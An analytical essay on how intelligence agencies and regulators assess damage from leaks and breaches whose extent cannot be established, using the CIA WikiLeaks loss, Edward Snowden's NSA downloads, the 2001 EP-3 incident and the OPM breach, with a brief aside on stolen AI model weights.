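# Damage assessments after security compromises whose extent cannot be determined

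## What a damage assessment is, and what can remain unknown

In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had hacking tools belonging to the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The agency concluded that an employee had stolen them about a year earlier. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated the loss at anywhere from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, almost 190 times as much. The task force could not narrow the range because nobody had been monitoring what users did on the network that held the files.

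A damage assessment is a formal study of what a compromise exposed, what harm follows and what the victim should do about it. A compromise is the exposure of protected information to someone not entitled to it, whether or not that person is known to have used it. Intelligence agencies write damage assessments after they catch a spy or a leaker. Companies, regulators and courts do similar work, usually under other names, after a data breach or the theft of a trade secret. All of them want to know the extent of the compromise, meaning who took the material, what they took, how long the theft went on and who has the material now. They often have to judge the harm without ever finding this out.

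### The American rules

The main US document is Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The directive dates from 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The Federation's list of *Intelligence Community Directives* still included it in July 2026, with no successor.

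Under the directive, agencies must conduct a damage assessment when there is an "actual or suspected" compromise of classified national intelligence that may damage national security. The duty therefore applies even if no one has established that a secret got out or that harm would follow.

If the compromised material came from a single agency and affects no other, the head of that agency conducts the damage assessment after confirming this with the National Counterintelligence Executive. If several agencies have a stake, they carry out a joint "Community" assessment, which the Executive either leads or facilitates. The Executive also became director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) when ODNI set it up in December 2014, as Defense Daily reported. NCSC's web page *Damage Assessments* (2020) describes the center as both conducting assessments and coordinating them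 across agencies. ODNI was considering shrinking or closing the center, according to Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). However, the then Director, Tulsi Gabbard, was still giving it assignments in 2026, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*.

The directive requires a damage assessment to cover ten items. Assessors must identify the compromised material and describe how the compromise happened. They must evaluate its impact, considering the classification level, the amount of information, how long the compromise lasted, how many organisations it affects and the remaining service life of the affected systems. They must estimate the actual or potential damage, identify any foreign involvement, and find the security weaknesses that allowed the compromise.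 They must also judge how likely the material is to spread to further people or governments, and what harm that would do. Finally, they must identify where further damage will occur if nobody acts, make recommendations, and write a summary that others can use in later cases.

This list is sensible, and an assessor with good records could work through it. For "the amount of information", the CIA's task force could have given only its range. The directive contains no standard of proof and no rule for a loss that nobody can measure.

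An equity review is narrower than a damage assessment and usually comes earlier. "Equity" is government usage for a stake in something. Reviewers list what may have been lost, which agency produced it, which agencies have an interest in it, and which programs, operations or assets it might affect. They don't analyze the loss or make recommendations. After the CIA theft, an equity review would have listed the tools on the network and the operations that relied on them, while a damage assessment would have gone on to judge which of those operations had to end. Reviewers can work quickly from an inventory because they don't need to know what the thief took, but readers can easily mistake their list of what was exposed for a list of what was stolen.

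The directive covers only classified national intelligence. Other rules cover the government's other classified information, and they also apply when a compromise is only suspected. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding*, anyone who knows that classified information "has been or may have been lost" must report it at once, and agency heads must have procedures for assessing the damage. The White House science office has a similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss or possible compromise*, where the stated purpose of the report is to allow a damage assessment.

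Section 3235a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to notify the congressional intelligence committees within seven days of learning of an "actual or potential" significant compromise of classified national intelligence. The Director, or the head of the agency the material came from, must also start a damage assessment within those seven days, but only "in the case of an actual disclosure or compromise." The assessment must follow Directive 732 or whatever replaces it.

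The directive requires an assessment of a suspected theft that nobody can confirm, while the statute requires only a notice. Under the section of the U.S. Code that Congress added in December 2023, once an assessment required by the statute has begun, the Director must brief the committees and give them copies of the disclosed documents within 30 days, then every 90 days until the work is finished, and must send them the final version. None of these deadlines apply to an assessment that only the directive requires. For a potential compromise, the committees get a summary of the facts, a summary of what may have been revealed and a first appraisal of the potential damage. They can ask for more, but the section gives them no right to it. The directive is also the Director's own policy, so a Director can rewrite it.

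The narrower statutory duty is defensible because agencies often find signs of intrusion, and a full study of each one would overwhelm the people who write them. But the section does not define "actual" or "potential", and deciding when a case has moved from potential to actual depends on evidence the victim may never have collected. An agency with poor monitoring and records can therefore remain indefinitely in the "potential" category, where its statutory duties are lighter.

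### Seven questions between a break-in and a harm

Words like "compromised" and "stolen" are often used to cover several separate events. To establish that an intruder damaged an interest, an assessor has to answer seven questions, and any one of them can remain unanswered even when others have good answers.

1. Could the intruder reach the material? On the CIA network, users shared administrator-level passwords and most of the sensitive cyber weapons had no barriers between them, so a list of official permissions would not have told an investigator who could open what.
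2. Did the intruder copy it? In November 2026 the press reported a breach of a system that the CIA and ODNI used to analyse public information, but the reports did not establish whether anyone had "viewed, copied or removed" the data, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*.
3. Did the copy leave? The CIA network had no effective controls on removable drives, so even a record of a copy made at a desk would not have shown whether the drive went out of the building.
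4. Who received it? WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's files, but nothing obliges a second recipient to do the same.
5. Did the recipient understand it? WikiLeaks published user guides, training guides and a limited amount of source code, and whether a given reader could build a working tool from them depends on skills that the CIA cannot observe.
6. Did the recipient use it? A foreign security service could have read the guides to learn what a CIA break-in looks like, checked its own computers and told nobody.
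7. What did that change? One effect is public: the leak let researchers at the security firm Symantec tie the CIA to a hacking group they had tracked since 2011, as reported in Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020). How many operations the agency lost as a result, and how many its targets would have discovered anyway, is much harder to say.

The official vocabulary covers only part of this chain. In ODNI's *Glossary of Security Terms, Definitions, and Acronyms* (2008), "access" means the "ability or opportunity to obtain knowledge" of classified information, which covers only the first link. The glossary uses "disclosure" for showing someone information without giving them anything to keep. A person who reads a document and remembers it has therefore taken information through the second and third links without moving a file. Technical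 evidence about copying helps in assessing bulk theft but is of very little use in determining what an employee remembers. The glossary defines a damage assessment as an analysis of the impact of "a disclosure", which presupposes that a disclosure took place. ODNI widened the idea in 2014, when it included suspected cases in Directive 732.

For any particular item, the first four questions build on one another, since a file must be taken before anyone else can receive it. Proof of a later step therefore proves the earlier ones. If a stolen document turns up in a newspaper, the assessor no longer has to ask whether the thief could reach it. Doubt about an earlier step also limits how likely the later ones can be. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an intruder copied a file, the chance that a foreign government received it through that theft is at most 30 per cent, and any further doubt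 lowers it.

Neither rule gives a total. WikiLeaks' publications proved four links for the files that appeared, but not for anything else on the network. The task force assessed "with moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, where the CIA kept the final versions of its tools, although WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its holdings. The task force reasoned that the folder was better protected than the rest and that its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. It also noted that WikiLeaks had published older code from elsewhere on the network when Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit.

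The first two reasons concern the difficulty of the theft, so they hold regardless of who received the files. The third is weaker because it assumes that WikiLeaks would have published the better material if it had it, and WikiLeaks said it was holding things back. "Moderate confidence" seems about right, though the judgement covers only WikiLeaks. Even this limited judgement depended on luck, since the task force admitted that if the thief had been working for a hostile state and nobody had published the files, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

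The seventh question covers both the harm to the victim and the advantage to the adversary, which assessors need to keep separate. An older regulation, the U.S. Army's *Compromise of Classified Information*, requires investigators to report the known or probable damage to national security and, as a separate finding, the possible advantage to foreign powers. Either can occur without the other. An agency that fears a foreign service has learned an informant's name may have to pull the informant out, and it then loses the source whether or not the service ever had the name. The harm is real even though none of the steps between the compromise and the harm has been proven. A rival can also save years of work while the victim's own program continues unchanged.

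### Why a stolen copy is hard to see

Most of what an investigator can learn about the early links comes from access records, the logs showing which account opened, copied or sent which file, and when. A log entry identifies an account, which several people may share. It shows that someone opened a file, but not whether anyone read it. A record of copying does not prove exfiltration, the movement of copied data out of the victim's systems.

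Such records do not always exist. The Code of Federal Regulations requires US agencies to keep administrative controls on classified information, which may include records of access, inventory and reproduction, only where their other safeguards are insufficient to deter and detect unauthorized access. The CIA's network lacked user monitoring and a robust server audit, even though it had passed its certification and met every agency requirement of the time. Arguments over how many files Edward Snowden copied from the National Security Agency, and over what intruders took from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), have centered on similar gaps.

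An empty log is therefore reassuring only if detection coverage is high. Detection coverage is the probability that a theft, had it happened, would have left a trace that investigators would find. On the CIA's network, a large theft went unnoticed for a year, so an empty log there would have been almost no evidence that nothing was stolen.

Some safeguards for secret papers work because a thief who takes an object disturbs it, leaving a folder missing or a seal broken. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one permitted way to protect a safe holding Top Secret papers is for a cleared employee to inspect it every two hours. Anyone who sends classified papers outside a facility must enclose them in two layers that will show signs of tampering. A spy with a camera could always get around such safeguards, but had to handle each page. Copying a digital file leaves the original intact and in place,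 so checking for missing files won't reveal that it was copied.

Much of the difficulty arises because the owner still has the original. He may never learn of the theft, or he may learn of it but be unable to date it. Recovering the thief's copy does not undo the loss, since there may be other copies. He has lost exclusive possession, and the value of that depends on what other people do next. Unlike the owner of a stolen truck, who knows his loss on the day it disappears, the owner of a stolen design has to find out what a stranger has done with it, perhaps years later and in another country.

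The same is true of the files at the centre of an AI company's business. A model like the one behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which its developer adjusts little by little during training to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes enormous computing power and a great deal of research. But the result is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

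The first four questions apply to weights without adjustment, but the fifth applies badly. A foreign engineer with a stolen weapon design has to understand it before building anything, and may fail. Someone with stolen weights can use the model without understanding why the numbers have the values they do. They need only suitable software and enough of the right chips, so for weights the fifth question becomes one about computing power.

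## Working out what Edward Snowden copied

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Within days Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked for the agency in Hawaii, named himself as the source. He was already in Hong Kong, and on 23 June he flew to Moscow. Three years later the government still had only estimates of how much he had taken, and public figures ranged from tens of thousands of documents to 1.7 million.

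The fullest public account of the investigation is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Staff of the committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, spent two years on the review. To avoid interfering with a future trial, they did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The account is therefore largely the NSA's own. Censors blacked out much of the technical detail before the review was released.

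### What the network recorded

Snowden was a systems administrator whose job included moving large numbers of files between the agency's internal servers. According to the committee, his unauthorized mass downloading began on 12 July 2012. He used bulk-download tools that the NSA kept on its network for administrators, and saved the files in his own storage space there. Later he used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal drives. He also talked several colleagues into giving him their login details, which let him open material that his own account could not.

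The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but the committee found that Snowden's copying did not trigger them because his legitimate work already involved large transfers. Unnamed officials had given the New York Times a different reason in December 2013, according to WVTF's *New York Times: U.S. May Never Know Extent Of Snowden Leaks* (2013). They said the Hawaii site had not yet received the system that would have warned supervisors about someone opening so many secret files.

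The two explanations call for different repairs. An agency can install a missing alarm. But if the alarm was there and treated Snowden's copying as normal, it would have caught almost no administrators who stole files. A second alarm of the same kind would not have helped, because software that measures volume cannot tell why someone is moving a file. In 2012 a colleague noticed that Snowden's drive held far more than most people's and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his job.

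Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. The committee found that the NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktop computers while they were connected. But in 2012 the Hawaii site was halfway through replacing desktops with terminals that only display a "virtual" computer running on a central server. In the meantime, many staff used a hybrid, a full desktop machine that only ran the virtual one. The hybrids left a gap in the monitoring. Censors removed the explanation of the gap, and the committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about it. Snowden asked for a hybrid in late August 2012 and needed no special approval, because the machines were common there.

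In late March 2013 Snowden took a new job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk was in a different building and had no hybrid machine, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours. The committee concluded that he had no reason to go there except to remove documents. The trips are therefore strong evidence that he was taking files, but they don't show how many he took.

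### What investigators could rebuild

The investigators had decent records of what Snowden collected on the network but poor records of what he carried away. General Keith Alexander, who had just retired as head of the NSA, said in an interview that The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) reprinted in part, "I don't think anybody really knows what he actually took with him." The agency could accurately count "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", which came to more than a million documents.

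This evidence shows what Snowden could access and gives some indication of what he copied, but it does not show what left the building. Investigators had two ways to learn more.

One method was to rebuild the collection Snowden had been copying from. By June 2014 officials had pieced together a replica of the top-secret files as they stood when he was copying, and said it gave them a better idea of what he might have taken. A replica helps because the files on a working network keep changing, and a year-old record of a visit to a folder is of limited use without knowing what the folder held that day.

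The other approach was to start from the documents that newspapers had published and infer what else he had copied. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sorted the documents into three tiers. The second tier held those that, according to the forensic evidence, Snowden would have collected along with the published ones. If he copied a whole folder and one document from it appeared in a newspaper, he probably had the others at some point. It is reasonable to infer that he copied these documents, since his tools copied everything they reached. The inference that he took them with him is weaker, because he had months to sort them before leaving.

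In 2013 the agency was slow to admit publicly the limits of its attempts to work out what Snowden had copied. In July Alexander told the Aspen Security Forum that he knew what Snowden had taken. In August officials contradicted him to NBC News, HuffPost (2013) reported, and one described the government as "overwhelmed". Government Executive's *An 'Overwhelmed' NSA Still Doesn't Know What Snowden Took* (2013) reported that the officials blamed the NSA for doing little to separate one body of data from another and for its poor ability to audit what users did. In December unnamed officials told the New York Times that investigators had spent "hundreds and hundreds of man-hours" on the attempt and might never know everything he had extracted.

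### The competing counts

Several numbers were in circulation by then, and writers often treated them as rival answers to one question. Most of them answer different questions.

The largest figure for the number of files Snowden copied is 1.7 million. On 8 January 2014 the Defense Department sent Congress talking points stating that he "downloaded nearly 1.7 million files". The talking points can't be the origin of the number, although VICE News, which obtained them through a lawsuit, presented them that way. The CBS program *60 Minutes* had already advertised a theft of "an alleged 1.7 million documents" on 13 December 2013, in a message that The Intercept reproduced. The number's origin is still unclear.

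The papers that VICE News obtained also include an internal estimate that Snowden took "over 900,000" Defense Department files. Alexander said in October 2013 that Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 documents with reporters, according to Reason's *NSA: Snowden May Have Leaked up to 200,000 Files*. Glenn Greenwald, who wrote the first stories and held one of the fullest sets, consistently put the number at "tens of thousands", as Julian Sanchez (2014) noted in *The Pentagon report on Snowden's 'grave' threat is gravely overblown*.

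| Figure | What it counts | How far along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 million (Defense Department, January 2014) | Files Snowden touched and may have downloaded | Reached; copied in part |
| About 1.5 million (House Intelligence Committee, 2016) | Files he "removed", leaving out 374,000 blank ones | Copied, on the forensic evidence; the committee assumes that they left |
| Over 900,000 (Defense Intelligence Agency papers) | The Defense Department files within the total | The same |
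| 50,000 to 200,000 (Alexander, October 2013) | Documents he gave to reporters | Received, on the victim's estimate |
| Tens of thousands (Greenwald) | Documents in the reporters' archive | Received, on a recipient's word |
| Under 0.1 per cent of 1.5 million (House Intelligence Committee, August 2016) | Documents that the press had published or referred to | Received, and mostly open to anyone |

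The drop from 1.7 to 1.5 million looks like a correction, and officials presented it as one. In June 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told the columnist David Ignatius that Snowden seemed to have taken less than first thought. "A lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down," Clapper said. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Snowden's impact being reassessed* gives figures from a senior official. About 300 documents were already in print, and officials believed that the media held another 200,000. Snowden had probably downloaded a third group of about 1.5 million, down from 1.77 million, and nobody knew where those documents were.

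The three groups together, however, total 1.7 million. CBS had also used both numbers in December 2013, when it advertised a theft of 1.7 million documents and told viewers that Snowden probably still had access to 1.5 million he had not leaked. So the 1.5 million may be the old total minus what the reporters had. By 2016 the committee was using it for all three groups together. Clapper's remark that some attempted downloads failed is specific, and he had little to gain by inventing it. But the published figures do not show how much the estimate really fell.

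The blank documents don't explain the change either. Snowden downloaded 374,000 of them from an Army message system, and subtracting them from 1.77 million would leave about 1.4 million. If the blanks are added back to the committee's total, roughly one file in five was empty. A person choosing documents to leak would not have picked blank ones, so the number of files he copied doesn't show how many he chose to leak. The committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know the full contents of what he had.

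The House Intelligence Committee says in one place that Snowden removed "more than" 1.5 million documents and in another "nearly" 1.5 million. Its announcement, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), gives "an estimated 1.5 million", which is the most accurate of the three.

The committee found that the documents published or referred to by the press were less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, and called them "merely the tip of the iceberg". That percentage assumes that Snowden took 1.5 million documents, which is disputed. A tenth of one per cent of 1.5 million is 1,500, and if he took only 50,000, those 1,500 would be three per cent.

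None of the large numbers is a firm upper limit. They rest on access records from an agency whose own officials called its auditing poor, and Snowden sometimes acted under other people's names. Investigators' count of what he touched could be accurate if they traced all his actions to him, but the true number is higher if they missed some. Nobody outside the government can check whether they did.

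### The Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment

The figure of 900,000 military files comes from a separate inquiry. In July 2013 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the armed forces, set up a task force to find and assess the Defense Department material among the files Snowden copied. Between 200 and 250 people worked on it on any given day. Its first assessment, with information as of 18 December 2013, is now public, but nearly every page is withheld. In the released part, the task force confirms that it looked only at "non-NSA Defense material" and describes the scope of the compromised knowledge as "staggering".

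A request for the DIA's inventory of the documents was no more successful. After almost a year, the agency released one heavily censored document out of 112, according to MuckRock's *Heavily redacted Snowden impact assessment leaves out Snowden's name*. Outsiders therefore have a total but not the list of documents it was based on.

They also cannot tell what the task force meant by "compromised". The blogger Marcy Wheeler, in emptywheel's *Why Can't Jason Leopold Have the Information Mike Rogers Already Leaked* (2014), took it to mean everything that Snowden's download tool had accessed. Sanchez, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, took it to mean everything officials believed he had copied. The two amounts may differ a good deal, since Clapper said that Snowden could not download much of what he looked at.

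Sanchez's more basic complaint was that the assessment measured what might happen, while politicians quoted it as harm already done. He also suspected that the task force called the impact "grave" because of how top-secret documents are defined. Officials are supposed to mark a document top secret only if its disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage", so any theft of top-secret documents would count as grave, whatever they contained. The released text includes that definition in a passage on classification levels, but too little survives to show whether the assessors relied on it. He is right that the label alone proves nothing, but the task force's staff were also going through the files.

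Members of Congress asked DIA briefers why a man who said he wanted to reform the NSA had acquired so many files that had nothing to do with it. They were told that he "appeared to have acquired all files he could reach". Snowden replied that the charge rested on the "baseless premise" that he was after military information. Both accounts can be right, because a bulk-download tool copies files regardless of subject. VICE News found no published story that drew on the military files, so press coverage does not confirm that these files, the largest category, ever left the building.

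### Objections to the committee's account

Snowden dismissed the committee's findings as "rifled with obvious falsehoods" in a message quoted in The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). According to The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016), his lawyer Ben Wizner had already called the figure of 1.5 million "nonsensical" and argued that the committee was counting what Snowden might have had access to.

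Alexander's words support Wizner on this point, but some defenders went further. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argues that Snowden moved 1.5 million documents because that was his job, and that the figure is "already debunked". Alexander gave the first claim some support when he said that Snowden was responsible for moving data and had thumb drives for the purpose, according to DVIDS's *Alexander: Terrorists Benefit from Snowden's Actions*, a US military news report. Routine transfers could well have inflated the count, but they don't explain the searches of colleagues' drives or the evening trips to the old desk. Critics have shown that the government hasn't proved the figure, but nobody has debunked it by showing that the true number is lower.

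The same ambiguity affects the starting date. Wheeler noted in emptywheel's *Working Thread*, her page-by-page commentary on the review, that Snowden explained the July 2012 downloads as part of moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. The date matters for understanding his motives because he later called Clapper's March 2013 testimony to Congress his breaking point. It also affects the count, because an early start adds months of ordinary work to the total.

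Barton Gellman, a journalist who disclosed at the outset that he had received one of the archives, attacked the committee's reliability in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. The committee claimed that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the state's test report, with a score, a date and a diploma number. The committee also claimed that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, but the Army paperwork Gellman examined recorded stress fractures in both legs. On the number of documents, Gellman quoted Michael Flynn, who ran the DIA at the time, as saying "we assume that he took" every document he could reach.

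The biographical errors matter because of how they arose, although they have no direct bearing on how many files left Hawaii. Committee staff relied on an NSA security official about Snowden's Army discharge, and the official got it wrong. They also got the document count from the intelligence agencies. They misnamed the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, one of the two networks the documents came from. The committee's figure of 1.5 million therefore repeats the agencies' estimate and should carry no more weight than that estimate.

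The committee had complained that, although the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents, the intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset and stopped short of the second and third tiers. Wheeler also took this as a sign that officials trusted the security of the remaining documents, or had confirmed that there were no others. That is possible, but cost would explain the decision equally well, and without evidence of what the officials were thinking, we can infer very little from it about what Snowden had.

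### Snowden's own account

Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had left clues so that NSA investigators could distinguish the files he copied from those he only touched, according to Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014). He wanted the agency to see that he was not a spy and to have time to prepare for what newspapers would publish. He believed that the auditors missed the clues and reported all 1.7 million documents he had touched, and that he had taken far fewer.

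Snowden has good reason to prefer a low number, and no one has published a clue of the kind he describes. His use of colleagues' login details also makes it less likely that he wanted to leave a readable trail. But he was right about what the number measured, and Alexander, who had no wish to help him, had said much the same three months earlier.

Snowden says that he took no documents to Russia. According to *Wired*, as excerpted in beSpacific's *Extensive interview of Edward Snowden*, three groups held the copies by 2014: the media company that Greenwald and the film-maker Laura Poitras had set up, the *Guardian* (whose set was by then in the custody of the New York Times), and Gellman. In October 2013 Snowden had said that he gave everything to journalists in Hong Kong and kept nothing. Business Insider found this hard to reconcile with an interview of 12 June 2013, two days after he parted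 from Greenwald and Poitras, in which he still spoke of material he had access to. Both statements could be true if he got rid of the rest before his flight on 23 June, but the only evidence for that is his word.

The House Intelligence Committee's case that Snowden gave material to Russia is weaker than its tone suggests. In its list of highlights, the committee asserted that Snowden "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services", and it cited a Russian legislator who said in June 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence". Contact does not show that files changed hands, and the legislator's remark, as the committee quotes it, does not specify what Snowden shared or when. However, Snowden's denial covers only documents, not what he remembered of them. Wheeler also noted a partly redacted line about encrypted hard drives that Snowden left behind when he fled.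 If they held NSA files, there was at least one more copy to account for.

Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's task force on the leak, thought immunity for Snowden was worth discussing in return for securing whatever he still held. He told *60 Minutes* that he would need "more than just an assertion" from Snowden and that his bar would be very high. Alexander opposed the idea because the next thief would expect the same deal. His objection was reasonable, but by December 2013 the agency had learned most of what it could from its logs, and Snowden, who knew most about the rest, was in Moscow.

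## Bounding a loss when no access records exist

Many victims did not log activity on their systems during the intrusion, so they cannot count the files the intruder touched, as the NSA could with Edward Snowden. Investigators instead list everything the intruder could have reached, establish the dates between which he could have reached it, and treat the whole list as an upper bound on what he took.

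The dates matter because the contents of a system change. Suppose a server holds 1,000 files, and every month its users delete 100 and add 100 new ones. An intruder with access for 20 months could have copied 3,000 different files, but an inventory made the day he was discovered would list only 1,000. To get a true upper bound, assessors need an inventory for every day of the exposure window, the period in which he could have had access. Officials tried to recover a missing inventory of this kind when they built a replica of the files Snowden was copying from.

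The bound is too wide if the intruder copied less than he could reach, and the victim may then abandon operations unnecessarily or warn people whose records nobody took. A bound that is too narrow is worse, because people rely on an upper bound to be safe. This can happen if the intruder arrived earlier or stayed later than investigators think, or if the inventory is incomplete. It can also happen if he took something, such as passwords or network diagrams, that let him into systems that were not on the list.

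### The EP-3 aircraft

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a plane that intercepts radio and radar signals. The damaged EP-3E landed on China's Hainan Island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* tried to establish what was aboard the aircraft when it left Japan and what the crew had managed to destroy or throw into the sea. This was hard even though an aircraft is a closed container and investigators knew to the minute when it took off and roughly what had happened since. Nobody had controlled or inventoried the interception equipment and material that went out on such flights, and the inventories that did exist lacked the detail to show reliably what was in the computers and papers. The crew had also taken a substantial amount of classified material that the mission didn't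 need.

The team therefore had to rebuild the inventory from the crew's memories and from experiments. It reviewed their first debriefings and interviewed all 24 crew members again, promising to use their answers only for the damage assessment. It also re-enacted the crew's attempts at destruction and examined the plane after China returned it. The team's list of compromised equipment and information fills about 15 pages, but the team had less confidence in the parts covering electronic media and personal notes.

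They assumed that China would fully exploit everything on the list, but still rated the damage to American interception of Chinese signals as low overall and medium for tactical interception, which supports forces in the field. They defined "medium" as significant damage from which the US could recover with concerted effort. They also rated the damage to American encryption as low, because its designers expect to lose machines. An encryption machine is of little use without its key, which users normally change every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the US had replaced every key except the worldwide one for GPS. The interception equipment had no comparable safeguard, and its protection depended on the crew destroying it in time. Two losses of equally uncertain extent could therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on what the owner had prepared.

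By July 2001 the US had detected no change in Chinese communications that it could trace to the incident. That is weak evidence after only three months, and the team warned that it might take several years to judge what China had done with the material. The public learned little of this at the time. According to CBS News, a redacted Navy report did not assess the damage. The fuller study, which is the best public account of the compromise, was among the documents Edward Snowden leaked and appeared in 2017 with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China*.

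### The OPM breach

A computer network is a much harder case, because people can enter it without anyone noticing. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, then also ran the background checks on most people who needed a security clearance. In June and July 2015 it announced that intruders had stolen records on millions of them. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, named China as the "leading suspect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015). China called such speculation neither "responsible nor scientific".

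The main public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year's investigation. Most of the dates below come from the committee's shorter *Timeline of Key Events* (2016).

Malware that investigators found in 2015 showed that someone had access to OPM's network in July 2012. Investigators linked the next traces, from November 2013, to the theft of manuals and other technical documents. In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM began to log traffic in and out of the system that handled background checks only after that warning, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*.

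OPM and US-CERT chose to watch the intruder for a while before expelling him, and he kept copying documents during that time. They removed him on 27 May 2014, in an operation they called the "Big Bang", after he put keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers. But on 7 May someone had logged in with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks for OPM, and installed a separate way back in. Krebs on Security (2016), a website about computer crime, quotes the committee's finding that this second intruder, "Hacker X2", remained in the network after the Big Bang. The committee thought the two intrusions were probably connected.

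| What the intruders took | When | How much | When OPM told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and other technical documents | Traces from November 2013; copying seen in spring 2014 | Unknown | July 2014, after press reports |
| Background-check records | July and August 2014 | 21.5 million people | July 2015 |
| Personnel records | December 2014 | 4.2 million people | June 2015 |
| Fingerprints | On or around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million people | July 2015, as 1.1 million |

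All three mass thefts happened after the date when OPM believed it had ended the intruders' access. An assessor who in June 2014 had used OPM's dates to set an upper bound on the loss would have missed most of the damage.

The stolen manuals may have helped with the later thefts. A witness who had worked on the response told the House Oversight Committee that the manuals would make an attacker more familiar with how OPM had built its systems, and that some might contain account or machine names. If so, the most useful thing the intruders took in the spring was information about where to find other data. OPM did not tell the public about this risk. In July 2014 it admitted that documents had left the network, but it did not connect them with background checks and said that no personally identifiable information had been taken. The committee's staff later found that the intruders had taken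 the names of certain contractors with the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. One of the committee's key findings was that OPM had misled the public on the extent of the damage.

### How long the gap lasted

The committee's staff concluded that, because OPM had kept too few logs, the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the intruders took. One staffer told Nextgov that the United States would probably never learn what data the intruders touched during a period of about 17 months.

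The dates in the report suggest a longer gap of about 20 months, from July 2012 to March 2014, when OPM began to log the background-check system. The staffer may have counted 17 months by stopping at December 2013, the date of investigators' earliest trace of the activity behind the theft of the background-check and personnel records. The longer figure is better for assessing what was taken from the background-check system, because a trace of an intruder in December doesn't show what he copied between then and March.

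Even 20 months is a minimum, because the earliest trace that investigators found dates from July 2012 and the intruders could have been there before then. The extra logging also failed to reveal the second intruder's malware in May 2014, and OPM did not discover him until April 2015. In June 2015 officials still could not determine the extent of the intrusion, according to Nextgov's *Hacked OPM and Background Check Contractors Lacked Logs, DHS Says*.

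According to the House Oversight Committee's timeline, the intruders "likely" first had access to OPM's mainframe, its large central computer, in June 2014. If that is right, they could not reach anything stored only on the mainframe during the 20 months, so the unknown loss would be smaller and consist mainly of documents and files from the rest of the network. However, investigators would have had to make this judgment from the same limited records that left the loss unknown.

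### What the OPM counts measured

At least one of the familiar totals for the OPM breach began as a count of what the database held, not of what was stolen. In June 2015 press reports put the number of people affected by the theft of background-check records at about 18 million. OPM explained that this figure came from the number of Social Security numbers in the database. In July it announced a total of 21.5 million: 19.7 million people who had applied for a check and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners. Two months later Clapper told senators that the intelligence agencies did not know specifically whose records the intruders had taken.

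The figures for people also overlap. The background-check and personnel totals add up to 25.7 million, but officials put the number of people affected at a little over 22 million, so roughly three million or more must have had records in both. OPM's first fingerprint figure, by contrast, was too low, rising from 1.1 million in July to 5.6 million later. Anyone who had treated the July figure as an upper limit would have wrongly told more than four million people that their fingerprints were safe.

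A count of Social Security numbers also leaves out people who have none. Clearance applicants had to list foreign contacts, and a foreign security service might be more interested in one of its own citizens who is friendly with an American official than in the official. Those contacts could be at risk without appearing in any of OPM's totals.

The boundary of the system was also uncertain. Hackers had also broken into two background-check contractors, KeyPoint and USIS, potentially exposing about 27,000 and 31,000 people respectively. Homeland Security could not work out how they got in because neither company had adequate logs. KeyPoint's chief executive testified that "we have seen no evidence of a connection" between the break-ins at his company and OPM. A committee aide replied that investigators had found no evidence because KeyPoint had never set up logs, and compared this to a shop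 with its security camera switched off. The aide was right that the statement had almost no value, because KeyPoint had almost no means of detecting a connection.

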